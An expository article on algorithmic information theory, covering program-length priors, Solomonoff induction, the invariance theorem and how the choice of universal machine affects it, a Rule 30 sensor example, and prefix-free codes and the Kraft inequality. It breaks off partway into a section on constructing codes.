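# Algorithmic information theory for weighing programs that produce an observer's data

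## Programs as explanations of what a sensor records

Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at its basic definition in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted it for a theory of inductive reasoning in which a hypothesis about the world is a program, the evidence is a string that the program should output, and shorter programs start with a higher probability than longer ones.

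In the simplest version of the problem, an observer's only data are the bits a sensor delivers one at a time. After a million bits, infinitely many programs would have output exactly that record, but they differ from bit 1,000,001 onward. Since they all fit the record perfectly, the observer needs some other criterion to decide how strongly to believe in each. Hutter (2010) discusses a version of this problem for theories of physics in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, pointing out that any model has rivals that agree with it about the past but differ from it from some chosen year on. Algorithmic information theory proposes program length as the criterion for weighing such rivals.

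### Machines, programs and plain complexity

A bit string is a row of 0s and 1s, and its length is the number of digits in it. In this theory, a machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It reads a bit string, follows a finite table of rules and writes another bit string. The usual mathematical model is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape.

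The machine's input string is the program. Some programs halt, meaning that the machine writes its output and stops. Others make it write forever, and others keep it running forever without any further output. Kolmogorov (1968) notes in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English printing of a 1965 article, that no fixed method determines whether running a given program will lead to a result.

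A universal machine is one that can imitate every other machine, given a suitable description of it. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, put the condition this way. For every machine $T$ there is a finite bit string $r_T$ such that

$$U(r_T\,p) = T(p) \quad \text{for every program } p.$$

The string $r_T$ works like an interpreter. When it is placed in front of any program written for $T$, $U$ outputs what $T$ would have output. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. There are many universal machines, and the shortest program for the same output may be longer on one than on another, but the difference never exceeds a constant that depends only on the two machines. From here on, $U$ is one fixed universal machine.

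The plain complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$ and halt:

$$C(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. "Plain" means that the definition puts no restriction on how programs are encoded. Take a string of a million bits that consists of 01 written 500,000 times. A program for it needs an instruction to repeat, the pattern 01 and the number 500,000, which takes 19 binary digits. The whole comes to perhaps a few hundred bits on a reasonable machine. Now take a million bits from a tossed coin. With overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string will output it, and the best one can do is a program that amounts to "print the following" with the million bits attached. "In order to program them we must write them out," as Kolmogorov (1968), in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability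 Theory*, remarked of such sequences.

The eye is a poor judge of which kind of string it has in front of it. The article *Randomness* sets these two side by side:

01000110110000010100111001

10010011011000111011010000

The first string lists all the binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. The second came from flipping a quarter. A fair coin gives both the same probability, 1 in $2^{26}$, so classical probability theory can't be used to classify one as regular and the other as not. Program length can, at least once the strings are long. A short program can still produce the first string when it is extended to a million digits, but a million more coin tosses would add about a million bits to the program needed for the second.

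Kolmogorov was similarly dissatisfied with the probabilistic theory of information, and asked what it could mean to speak of the amount of information in *War and Peace*. Under that theory, one would have to place the novel in a set of "possible novels" and assign a probability distribution to the set, and nobody knows what the set or the distribution should be. He therefore defined the amount of information as the length of the shortest program that produces the text, which doesn't require choosing a set or a distribution.

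A deterministic physical theory and its initial conditions together yield a definite sequence of observations, so one can write them as a program and count its bits. Hutter roughly estimated the length of such a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity. He guessed about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes, and thought the shortest program might be only a tenth of that. By these figures, which he calls a rule-of-thumb guess, the shortest program for most of known physics would be on the order of ten thousand bits.

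An observer with a running sensor needs a slightly different notion of success from the one in the definition of $C(x)$, because a program that outputs the record and then halts predicts nothing. The *observer-relevant programs* are those whose output matches what the sensor has recorded so far, whether or not they continue. Each new bit from the sensor rules out some of them.

### Bayes' rule in bits

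Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after the evidence $x$ has come in. It is proportional to the product of the prior, which is the probability of $h$ before any evidence, and the likelihood, which is the probability that $h$ gives to $x$:

$$P(h \mid x) \propto P(h)\,P(x \mid h).$$

Let the prior weight of a program of length $\ell(h)$ be $2^{-\ell(h)}$. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

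$$-\log_2 P(h \mid x) = \ell(h) + \bigl(-\log_2 P(x \mid h)\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when hypotheses are compared. The second term is the *data cost*, measured in bits like the program's length. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, and each recorded bit that the hypothesis treats as a fair coin toss halves the likelihood. The two kinds of bit therefore count equally, and a hypothesis whose total is ten bits lower than its rival's is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable.

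A deterministic program gives the record probability 1 if its output matches every bit, so the code length of the data given the program is zero. If any bit differs, the probability is 0 and the code length is infinite. Other hypotheses fall between these extremes. For example, one that gives probability 0.9 to the value it predicts for each bit needs about 0.15 bits when that value appears and about 3.3 bits when the other value does. If it is right nine times in ten, it averages 0.47 bits per recorded bit, less than half the 1 bit needed by a hypothesis that treats the record as fair coin tosses. Over a thousand recorded bits, this saves about 530 bits, which more than offsets a program 500 bits longer than the coin's.

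We can also count the bits for a coin-flip hypothesis by using a deterministic program instead of one that computes probabilities. This program copies out whatever bits follow it, and we attach the record itself. A 20-bit copying program and an $n$-bit record make a program of $20 + n$ bits. The first method gives the same total, counting 20 bits for the program and $n$ bits for the data.

Why $2^{-\ell(h)}$, though? Bayes' rule works with any prior, so the choice needs a defence of its own. One defence is that $2^{-\ell(h)}$ is the chance that someone tossing a fair coin for each digit would happen to spell out $h$. All programs of the same length then get the same weight, and Gács and Vitányi see in this a revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives that one has no reason to rank. (The weights add up to no more than 1 only if no program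 is the beginning of another, which is what self-delimiting programs secure. The ratio between two hypotheses does not depend on their sum.)

The choice of prior also draws on two older ideas. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts Epicurus, who held that one should never disregard a theory consistent with the evidence, with William of Ockham, whose razor removes all but the simplest. A prior that decreases with program length partly follows both, because it gives every program that matches the data some weight but gives long programs very little.

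### A camera feed as the whole of the evidence

This approach assumes that an observer's evidence is a string of bits. Hutter states the assumption explicitly, treating the observer's experience as a single binary sequence that gets longer with time. He considers this plainly true of a robot whose video camera feeds a digital computer, which stores the signal in a growing file. For people, he suggests the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves. To avoid arguments about human beings, he then lets a camera stand in for the observer. This is less restrictive than it looks, because people observe electrons and quasars only through the dials and screens of instruments, which a camera can film. Schooling, books and the results of experiments reach the observer through the same channel, so they are already in the file.

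The assumption is attractive because it presupposes so little. Hutter claims to need only that people can agree whether two finite bit strings are the same. Objects, colours and other minds can appear only in the programs that account for the evidence, not in the evidence itself. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a single sequence is general enough to represent problems that do not look like sequences. Whether the next raven will be black and what tomorrow's weather will be are questions about how a record continues, and they argue that one can recast classification and curve-fitting in the same way.

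People forget, so most of what their nerves carried last year is no longer available to them as evidence. Hutter offers two ways to handle this. One is to record all the nerve signals from birth and make them available on request, which no one can do. The other, more realistic option is to allow uncertain or partly remembered observations. The evidence is then no longer one definite string, so the simple test of matching it bit for bit no longer applies as it stands.

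A camera on a tripod records data but takes no actions. An observer who moves about and runs experiments affects which bits come next, and a theory of pure prediction does not model how the observer chooses those actions. Rathmanner and Hutter treat acting agents as an extension that combines prediction with decision theory.

If the evidence is the camera's file, a complete hypothesis has to output that file. A program that perfectly simulates the universe does not do this by itself, because it needs additional bits to pick out the camera's view from the rest of the simulation.

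### How the theory came about

The idea of treating induction as the continuation of a sequence goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence. According to Gács and Vitányi, John McCarthy proposed there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine compute a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues does not have that form. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had produced the sequence so far would produce a reasonable continuation if it kept running, and the discussion ended there.

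In a 1960 report, Solomonoff gave a sequence the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest binary description has $n$ digits. The full account, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), bases prior probabilities on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. Solomonoff writes in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented."

Kolmogorov approached the subject through information and randomness, and published in 1965. He wrote in *Logical Basis* in 1968 that he had reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's paper, which he said was the first on the subject as far as he knew. Chaitin had been studying the lengths of programs for Turing machines since the mid-1960s, and his 1969 paper contains a general definition of the same quantity, which is nevertheless known as "Kolmogorov complexity".

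Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied much of the rigour. He wrote a long survey of the field with Alexander Zvonkin, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts* (1970), and finished a dissertation in January 1971, which is available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin 2010). Solomonoff's first version used markers to show where a program ends, which led to sums that failed to converge without ad hoc repairs. Levin's framework removed this problem. Gács and Vitányi report that Levin found Solomonoff's informal style hard to digest and came to appreciate the 1964 paper only later. Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism, except that its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and he argued for rescaling them for years afterwards.

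### A ring of 1,024 cells

A very small world makes the quantities easier to follow. It is a ring of 1,024 cells, each either black or white, and at every tick of a clock all the cells change colour together according to a rule called Rule 30. Such a system is a cellular automaton: a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Under Rule 30 the new value of a cell is

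$$\text{left} \;\text{XOR}\; (\text{centre OR right}),$$

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. At tick 0 one cell is black and the rest are white. Black cells then spread outward by one cell per tick on each side, in an irregular pattern. The cell that started black, for instance, runs through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 over the first seven rows. The farthest cell is 512 places away, so the disturbance has reached the whole ring by tick 512.

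Starting at tick 1,024, a sensor over one cell records one bit per tick, 1 for black and 0 for white. The observer receives only these bits and does not see the ring or know the rule.

Two hypotheses could explain the stream. In the first, which is true, a world program generates the ring. We assume this program takes 60 bits. It contains the ring's size, rule and starting row, and it begins its output at tick 1,024, so the starting time needs no bits elsewhere. The address that picks out the sensor's cell takes another 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The rival hypothesis is that the stream is a series of fair coin tosses, and its program takes 20 bits.

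These lengths are invented for illustration. Kolmogorov expected even reasonable choices of machine to disagree by hundreds of bits, which would outweigh lengths this small. Once $U$ and the lengths are stipulated, however, the arithmetic is exact.

The ring hypothesis takes 70 bits however long the record grows, because it predicts every bit correctly. The coin hypothesis takes $20 + n$ bits after $n$ recorded bits. Before the sensor records anything, the coin hypothesis takes 50 fewer bits, which makes it about $10^{15}$ times as probable as the ring hypothesis. This difference shrinks by one bit with each recorded bit, so the two are equally probable after 50. After 80, the coin hypothesis takes 100 bits and the ring hypothesis still takes 70, so the odds are about a billion to one in favour of the ring.

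If bit 81 had instead been white where the program outputs black, the likelihood of the ring hypothesis would have dropped to zero, and no number of later matches could have raised it.

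## Choosing the machine that fixes program length

On the invented machine $U$, the ring hypothesis takes 70 bits and the coin hypothesis takes 20. These lengths would differ on another universal machine. For instance, a machine with a built-in command for cellular automata can run the ring from a shorter program than a machine that needs instructions for updating each cell. Since prior weight depends on program length, the choice of machine determines the prior. The invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice, but less than it first appears to.

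### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, and write $C_U(x)$ and $C_V(x)$ for the plain complexity of a string $x$ on each. Since $U$ can imitate $V$, there is a string $r$ such that $U(r\,p) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Call the shortest such string the translator from $V$ to $U$, and let $t_{V\to U}$ be its length. The translator in the other direction has length $t_{U\to V}$. Then for every string $x$,

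$$C_U(x) \le C_V(x) + t_{V\to U} \quad\text{and}\quad C_V(x) \le C_U(x) + t_{U\to V}.$$

To prove the first inequality, let $p$ be a shortest program that outputs $x$ on $V$, so its length is $C_V(x)$. Putting the translator $r$ in front of $p$ gives $U(r\,p) = V(p) = x$, so $r\,p$ is a program for $x$ on $U$ of length $t_{V\to U} + C_V(x)$. The shortest program for $x$ on $U$ can't be longer than that. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ proves the second inequality.

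If the translator from $V$ to $U$ is 300 bits long and the one from $U$ to $V$ is 500, a string with a complexity of 10,000 bits on $V$ has a complexity between 9,500 and 10,300 bits on $U$. The same translators work for every string, which is why textbooks say that complexity depends on the machine only "up to a constant".

The first inequality needs only $U$ to be universal, and $V$ can be any machine. Even if $V$ is tailored to a particular kind of data, its shortest program for that data can be shorter than $U$'s by at most the length of $V$'s description on $U$.

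The same inequalities hold for hypotheses, because a hypothesis that turns coin flips into a stream of sensor bits is itself a machine, and Müller (2010) proves them for machines as well as strings in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. But switching machines can lengthen one hypothesis and shorten another. A hypothesis that is $L$ bits shorter than its rival on one machine is therefore guaranteed to be at least $L - (t_{V\to U} + t_{U\to V})$ bits shorter on the other. With translators of 300 and 500 bits, it must be more than 800 bits shorter on the first machine before the theorem alone guarantees that it is also shorter on the second.

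### Long records and fixed records

For any two fixed machines, the constant stays the same as the record grows. A 500-bit difference could amount to 0.5 bits per recorded bit after 1,000 bits, but only 0.0005 after a million. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the theory, Sterkenburg (2026) accepts that the choice of machine is inconsequential in this precise sense.

We can also fix the record first and choose the machine afterwards. The difference in complexity then "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it. Müller gives a short construction that shows why. Let $s$ be the results of a million coin tosses, and let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine on which $s$ has no short program. Define a second machine by

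$$U_{\text{bad}}(0) = s, \qquad U_{\text{bad}}(1\,p) = U(p).$$

If the program is the single digit 0, this machine outputs $s$. If the program begins with 1, the machine runs the rest as a program for $U$, which makes the machine universal. Switching from $U$ to $U_{\text{bad}}$ reduces the complexity of $s$ from about a million bits to one bit, and raises the chance that random input produces $s$ from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to more than one half. This is consistent with the theorem because the translator from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U$ has to contain $s$, so it is about a million bits long.

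The same trick reverses which hypothesis is favored in the ring example. Suppose $V$ outputs the sensor's stream from the true ring when its program is 0, and runs anything after a leading 1 as a program for $U$. The ring hypothesis now takes 1 bit and the coin hypothesis takes 21. The coin hypothesis's 50-bit lead on $U$ becomes a 20-bit lead for the ring hypothesis on $V$, or odds of about a million to one.

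Choosing a less contrived machine also has a large effect. Suppose the designers of a third machine, $W$, often study cellular automata and give it a command for running them. A rule like Rule 30 assigns a colour to each of the eight patterns that three neighbouring cells can form, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such rules. On $W$, a leading 0 calls the command, the next eight digits select the rule, and ten more give the size of the ring. The command starts with one black cell and begins its output at tick 1,024. Another ten digits give the sensor's address, so the ring hypothesis takes 29 bits. A leading 1 passes the rest of the program to $U$, so the coin hypothesis takes 21 bits.

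| Bits recorded | Lead on $U$ | Lead on $W$ (automaton command) | Lead on $V$ (ring built in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin by 50 | coin by 8 | ring by 20 |
| 50 | none | ring by 42 | ring by 70 |
| 80 | ring by 30 | ring by 72 | ring by 100 |

The leads on $U$ and $V$ always differ by 70 bits. After the fifty-first recorded bit, the ring hypothesis leads on all three machines, so this difference no longer affects which hypothesis leads.

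More data help distinguish hypotheses only if the hypotheses give the data different probabilities. If two programs match every recorded bit, the difference in their lengths stays the same as the record grows, so the choice of machine alone determines how they rank until they disagree. Predictions of computable sequences still become accurate in the long run on any universal machine, but a bad choice of machine can make this take a long time.

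An agent that chooses its own actions may never recover from a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's method to action, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. The prior gives a high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from the policy, so AIXI never makes the departure that would show the prior to be wrong.

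### A universal machine in 232 bits

Kolmogorov's estimate that program lengths differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable machines is easier to judge with a universal machine small enough to write out in full. Tromp (2006) provides one in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*. He assigns a binary code to every expression in the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which everything is a function.

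Every expression is either a function of one input, which begins with λ, an application of one expression to another, or a variable that refers to an input. Variables are numbered outward through the enclosing λs, so 1 means the input of the nearest λ and 2 means the input of the next one out. The code is 00 for a λ, 01 for an application, and $i$ ones followed by a zero for variable $i$. The function λ1, which returns its input unchanged, is therefore 0010.

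| Expression | What it does | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| λ1 | returns its input | 4 |
| λλ1 | takes two inputs and returns the second | 6 |
| λλ2 | takes two inputs and returns the first | 7 |
| (λ11)(λ11) | runs forever | 18 |
| λλλ132 | combines two inputs into a pair | 19 |
| universal machine | runs any program in this code | 232 |

*Binary Lambda Calculus*, an archived web page about the language, prints the universal machine, which consists of 22 λs (44 bits), 35 applications (70 bits) and 36 variables (118 bits). The total matches the 232 bits stated in Tromp's entry to the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. A smaller machine may be possible, since the programmer Justine (2022) claims 170 bits (21.25 bytes) for an interpreter of this kind.

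Tromp's contest entry is an interpreter for the same language, written in C, and takes 650 bytes without the layout. That is 5,200 bits, about 22 times as long as the version in binary lambda calculus, partly because C source code uses eight bits per character. A universal machine that runs C can therefore run any binary lambda program after a prefix of roughly 5,200 bits, which gives an upper bound on the translator constant. A translator in the other direction would have to implement C in binary lambda calculus and would probably be much longer, since C has many more rules.

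A 5,200-bit translator is negligible compared with a year of video, but it is about half as long as the program Hutter guessed would suffice for most of known physics.

### Rules for choosing a machine

One proposal is to use the smallest universal machine, but size also has to be measured in some language. If we measure each machine by the length of its interpreter in its own language, an arbitrarily complicated machine can count as small. Müller describes a machine that skips a leading 0 and starts again at the next digit, but runs whatever follows a leading 1 as a program for some other machine $U$. The single digit 0 is then an interpreter for the whole machine, however complicated $U$ is. If we measure every interpreter in C instead, we need a reason for choosing C.

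A related proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator to some reference machine, and perhaps a short one back. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this has the same problem, because it only moves the choice to the reference machine. Small size still helps, because once we fix the language for descriptions, a machine with a 232-bit description cannot contain a million arbitrary bits.

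Another proposal is to use a familiar programming language such as Python. People can write programs in it and count their bits, and its designers had never seen the sensor's record. However, they lived in this world and gave the language commands that are useful in it. Notation similarly affects the length of physical laws. *Combinator Golf*, a web page about very short programs, points out that Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism take four equations in vector algebra but only one in geometric algebra.

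Some people favour Python because the laws of physics seem to be short in it. If they then count the shortness of those laws as a reason to believe them, they use the same observations twice. An observer who starts with some other machine can get the benefit of Python without this mistake, because programs that begin with a Python interpreter already have some prior weight and gain more if they predict the record well.

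A third rule is to fix the machine before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone who has seen 80 bits from the ring could build a machine on which the program 0 outputs those 80 bits and then white forever. This hypothesis takes 1 bit, and the ring hypothesis takes 71 bits if every other program needs a leading 1. The odds are then about $10^{21}$ to one that the cell will stay white. The first black cell refutes the hypothesis, but the same person can then build another machine that includes the new bits.

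Fixing the machine before seeing the record works because there are few short programs. On any one machine, fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible records of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the record. A machine chosen in advance is therefore unlikely to compress a random record much, but someone who has already seen the record can always choose a machine that does.

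The rule still allows a great many machines. It is also hard to reconcile with Hutter's picture, where the file contains an observer's entire experience, because no observer could choose a machine before that file began. In practice, one can fix the machine before the disputed bits arrive and use it for every rival hypothesis.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to avoid choosing one machine by averaging over all of them, giving more weight to natural ones. He started from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to run a program for $U$, whereas $U$ needs about a million to run one for $U_{\text{bad}}$. If machines imitated one another at random, we would expect to find $U$ far more often than $U_{\text{bad}}$.

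After a universal machine reads one bit of input, what it does with the rest of the input defines another machine. For example, after reading a 1, $U_{\text{bad}}$ behaves exactly like $U$. At least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine, so we can define a random walk among the universal machines. Each step follows a bit that leads to a universal machine, and a coin toss picks the bit if both do. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would be natural weights for the machines.

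Müller proves that no such pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. He constructs an endless chain $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, the walk moves to a fixed machine $U$, and otherwise it moves on to $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the chain halves at each stage, so the chance of never leaving it is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \cdots \approx 0.289.$$

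A walk that reaches $M_1$ thus has more than a one in four chance of following the chain forever, and the probability that the walk is at any particular machine tends to zero over time. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines have stable weights. In one example, every machine resets to a particular universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. The weights then depend on the choice of string and universal machine.

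Müller also shows that no set with stable weights can be the unique natural one. One can relabel the outputs of all the machines in any such set by a reversible computable rule, such as swapping 0 and 1. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as before and have the same weights, but they give those weights to different strings. Müller interprets this as renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, a camera's file could use 1 for black or for white.

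From this he concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he supports the wider claim by arguing that any method will face the ambiguity of renaming. Simple renamings may not matter much in practice, because swapping 0 and 1 adds only a few bits to a program. The theorems also do not rule out choosing a machine for a reason other than imitation, such as how easily someone could build it. Sterkenburg allows that there may be a good independent argument for a most natural machine, but adds that such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", that is, for expecting one kind of data over another.

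### Whether a finite constant is small enough

The invariance theorem guarantees that the constant is finite, but it can be, and usually is, larger than any record an observer will ever collect. Only finitely many strings have a trillion bits or fewer, and each can serve as a translator to $U$ for at most one machine, so all but finitely many universal machines need a translator of more than a trillion bits. If someone picks a universal machine without restriction, the theorem gives no useful assurance that the machine's results will agree with those of $U$.

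Defenders of the method reply that nobody picks machines that way. The languages people would seriously consider are small or familiar, and translators between them may take thousands of bits. A camera that delivers a million bits per second records about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits in a year, so a theory that predicts such a record even slightly better than its rivals will soon offset the length of a translator. An observer who started with an inferior machine does not have to start again either. If the translator from the better machine has $t$ bits, programs that begin with it already have about $2^{-t}$ of the prior weight, and they will overtake the others if they predict better.

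This is a good reply when the rival hypotheses predict different data and the record is long, but it doesn't help with rivals that have given the same prediction for every bit so far. According to Sterkenburg, Neth argued in 2023 that defenders can't both appeal to eventual agreement and claim that computable approximations make the method usable.

The reply also depends on an informal idea of which machines are reasonable. Defining a reasonable machine as a simple one is circular if program length is supposed to define "simple". We could rely on an intuitive sense of simplicity, as scientists often do, but then that judgement doesn't come from the theory.

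Defenders can also point out, correctly, that every Bayesian has to start with some prior, so the problem is not peculiar to algorithmic information theory. But this defence gives up much of the theory's claim to objectivity. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a suitable mixture of hypotheses, so an observer who chooses a machine makes the same kind of choice as any other Bayesian. Sterkenburg also reports that the theory's dependence on the machine is widely seen as one of its main challenges.

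### Checking a conclusion on a second machine

A conclusion has not been established if it changes when one reasonable machine is replaced by another. A machine is reasonable here if somebody might have chosen it before seeing the record and it has no built-in command for one of the rival hypotheses. The easiest way to check is to write each hypothesis in a second such machine's language and count the bits again. If that is too much work, one can estimate the lengths of the two translators, one in each direction between the languages, and see whether the leading hypothesis is ahead by more bits than their sum.

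In the ring example, the coin hypothesis's initial 50-bit lead does not pass the test. It falls to 8 bits on the machine with the automaton command, and a slightly more convenient command would remove it. After 80 recorded bits, the ring hypothesis leads on both machines, by 30 bits and by 72. If the 70 and 20 bits are the lengths of the shortest programs on $U$, and the translators are 300 and 500 bits long, the theorem guarantees that the ring hypothesis leads on both machines after 851 recorded bits. Its lead on $U$ is then 801 bits, which exceeds the translators' combined length of 800 bits.

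No amount of data will do the same for the ring hypothesis against a rival in which the ring runs normally for a million more ticks and then turns white forever, because both hypotheses match every bit until that tick. The rival's program is longer on $U$, perhaps by 30 bits, because it has to contain the date and an instruction to change the cells, and this difference stays constant. Ranking the two before that tick therefore requires comparing their programs on particular machines. The ordinary ring has the shorter program in any language where the rival has to be written as the ring plus an exception. This is true of the languages people use, but not of every universal machine.

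## Writing programs so that their lengths can act as probabilities

We can rank the ring hypothesis against one rival using only the difference between the lengths of their programs. But a probability is a share of a total, so lengths can act as probabilities only if the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of all programs have a finite sum. The sum is infinite on the machines that define plain complexity.

### Why plain lengths fail as weights

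There are $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$. If every string is a program with weight $2^{-n}$, the strings of each length contribute $2^n \times 2^{-n} = 1$ to the total, and the sum over all lengths is $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$, which is infinite.

Excluding strings that are not working programs doesn't make the sum converge. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that the sum diverges even for the programs that output one particular string $x$. Some machine ignores its input and always outputs $x$. Let $r$ be the string that makes $U$ imitate this machine. Then $r$ followed by any string is a program for $x$, and the weights of these programs add up to $2^{-\ell(r)}(1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots)$. Solomonoff's early sums had this problem.

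A steeper weight such as $4^{-\ell(p)}$ would give a finite sum, since the strings of length $n$ would then contribute only $2^{-n}$. But each bit of program would reduce the weight by a factor of 4, while each bit of data would reduce it by a factor of 2. After 80 recorded bits, the coin hypothesis would have weight $4^{-20} \times 2^{-80} = 2^{-120}$ as a program that computes probabilities, and $4^{-100} = 2^{-200}$ as a copying program with the record attached. These are two ways of writing the same hypothesis, so their weights should agree.

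This problem arises because coin tosses don't indicate where a program ends. If 011 and 0110 are both programs, someone who has tossed 0, 1, 1 can't tell whether to stop. A plain machine can tell where its input ends because it detects the blank after the last digit. Bédard points out that this blank is in effect a third symbol, although we measure program length as if there were only two.

### Prefix-free codes and the Kraft inequality

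A set of bit strings is *prefix-free* if none of them is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. If we use them as codewords, a reader can split a stream of them without separators by taking bits until they match a codeword and then starting again. The stream 0111010110 splits into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110.

The *Kraft inequality* states that the codeword lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ of any prefix-free set satisfy

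$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1.$$

In the proof, each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers from 0 up to 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that codeword. Each digit of the codeword halves the interval's width, starting from 1, so a codeword of length $\ell$ has an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$.

| Codeword | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 |
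| 110 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 7/8 to 1 | 1/8 |

If a number lies in the intervals of two codewords, its digits begin with both of them, so the longer codeword begins with the shorter one. A prefix-free set contains no such pair, so its intervals never overlap. Since they all fit between 0 and 1, their widths add up to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many codewords.

The chance that a series of coin tosses begins with a given codeword of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Since the codewords' intervals don't overlap, no series can begin with two different codewords, so their weights add like the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

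Relaxing the prefix-free rule to require only that every stream of codewords has one reading saves no bits. The codewords 0, 01, 011 and 111 meet this looser rule without being prefix-free. Each is one of the codewords above written backwards, so one can decode a stream of them from its far end. Bédard cites a theorem by Brockway McMillan that every code with unique readings satisfies the Kraft inequality. By the converse of the inequality, a prefix-free code with the same lengths then exists.

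### Codes for whole numbers

Programs often contain numbers, such as the size of a ring or the tick at which a sensor starts. How much a number adds to a program's length depends on the information the machine already has about it.

If the machine knows that a number picks out one of 1,024 cells, the number needs exactly ten binary digits. The machine reads ten digits and stops, so no end marker is necessary. In general, if $A$ is a finite set and $K(A)$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that lists it, each member $x$ has a program of length at most

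$$K(A) + \log_2 |A| + \text{constant},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of members. The ring hypothesis has this form, with 60 bits for the world and ten for the cell.

A number with no known limit costs more, because the machine also has to find out where its digits stop. The crudest solution is to write $n$ as $n$ zeros followed by a 1, which takes 1,001 bits for the number 1,000. The *Elias gamma code* applies this method only to the number of digits. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which has ten digits. The gamma code puts nine zeros in front:

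000000000 1111101000

The machine counts zeros until it meets the first 1, and then reads nine more digits. The total is 19 bits. The *Elias delta code* goes one step further and writes the number of digits itself in the gamma code. Ten is 1010 in binary, so its gamma code is 0001010. The digits of 1,000 follow, without the leading 1, which every number has:

0001010 111101000

This takes 16 bits. The delta code is the better choice for large numbers, though it loses to gamma on some small ones.

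| Number | Binary digits | Gamma code | Delta code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 39 | 28 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 59 | 38 |

Every such code is also a prior over the whole numbers. The gamma code gives $n$ a weight of roughly $1/n^2$. There are $2^k$ numbers with $k+1$ binary digits, each with a codeword of $2k+1$ bits, so together they get a weight of $2^{-(k+1)}$. Summing over all $k$ gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$, so the code leaves no probability unassigned.

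No prefix-free code can encode every $n$ in just $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, because the weights would then be proportional to $1/n$, and the series $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ grows without limit. Repeating the delta code's trick, by encoding the length of the length and so on, reduces the code length to about $\log_2 n + \log_2\log_2 n + \log_2\log_2\log_2 n$ plus still smaller terms. Bédard sets as an exercise the proof that, on any prefix-free machine, infinitely many numbers need more bits than the sum of those three terms, so the code can't be made much shorter.

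### Meeting length requests as they arrive

The Kraft inequality has a converse. If the weights of a list of lengths add up to at most 1, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. When the whole list is known in advance, this is easy to prove by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and giving each one the leftmost interval that is still free.

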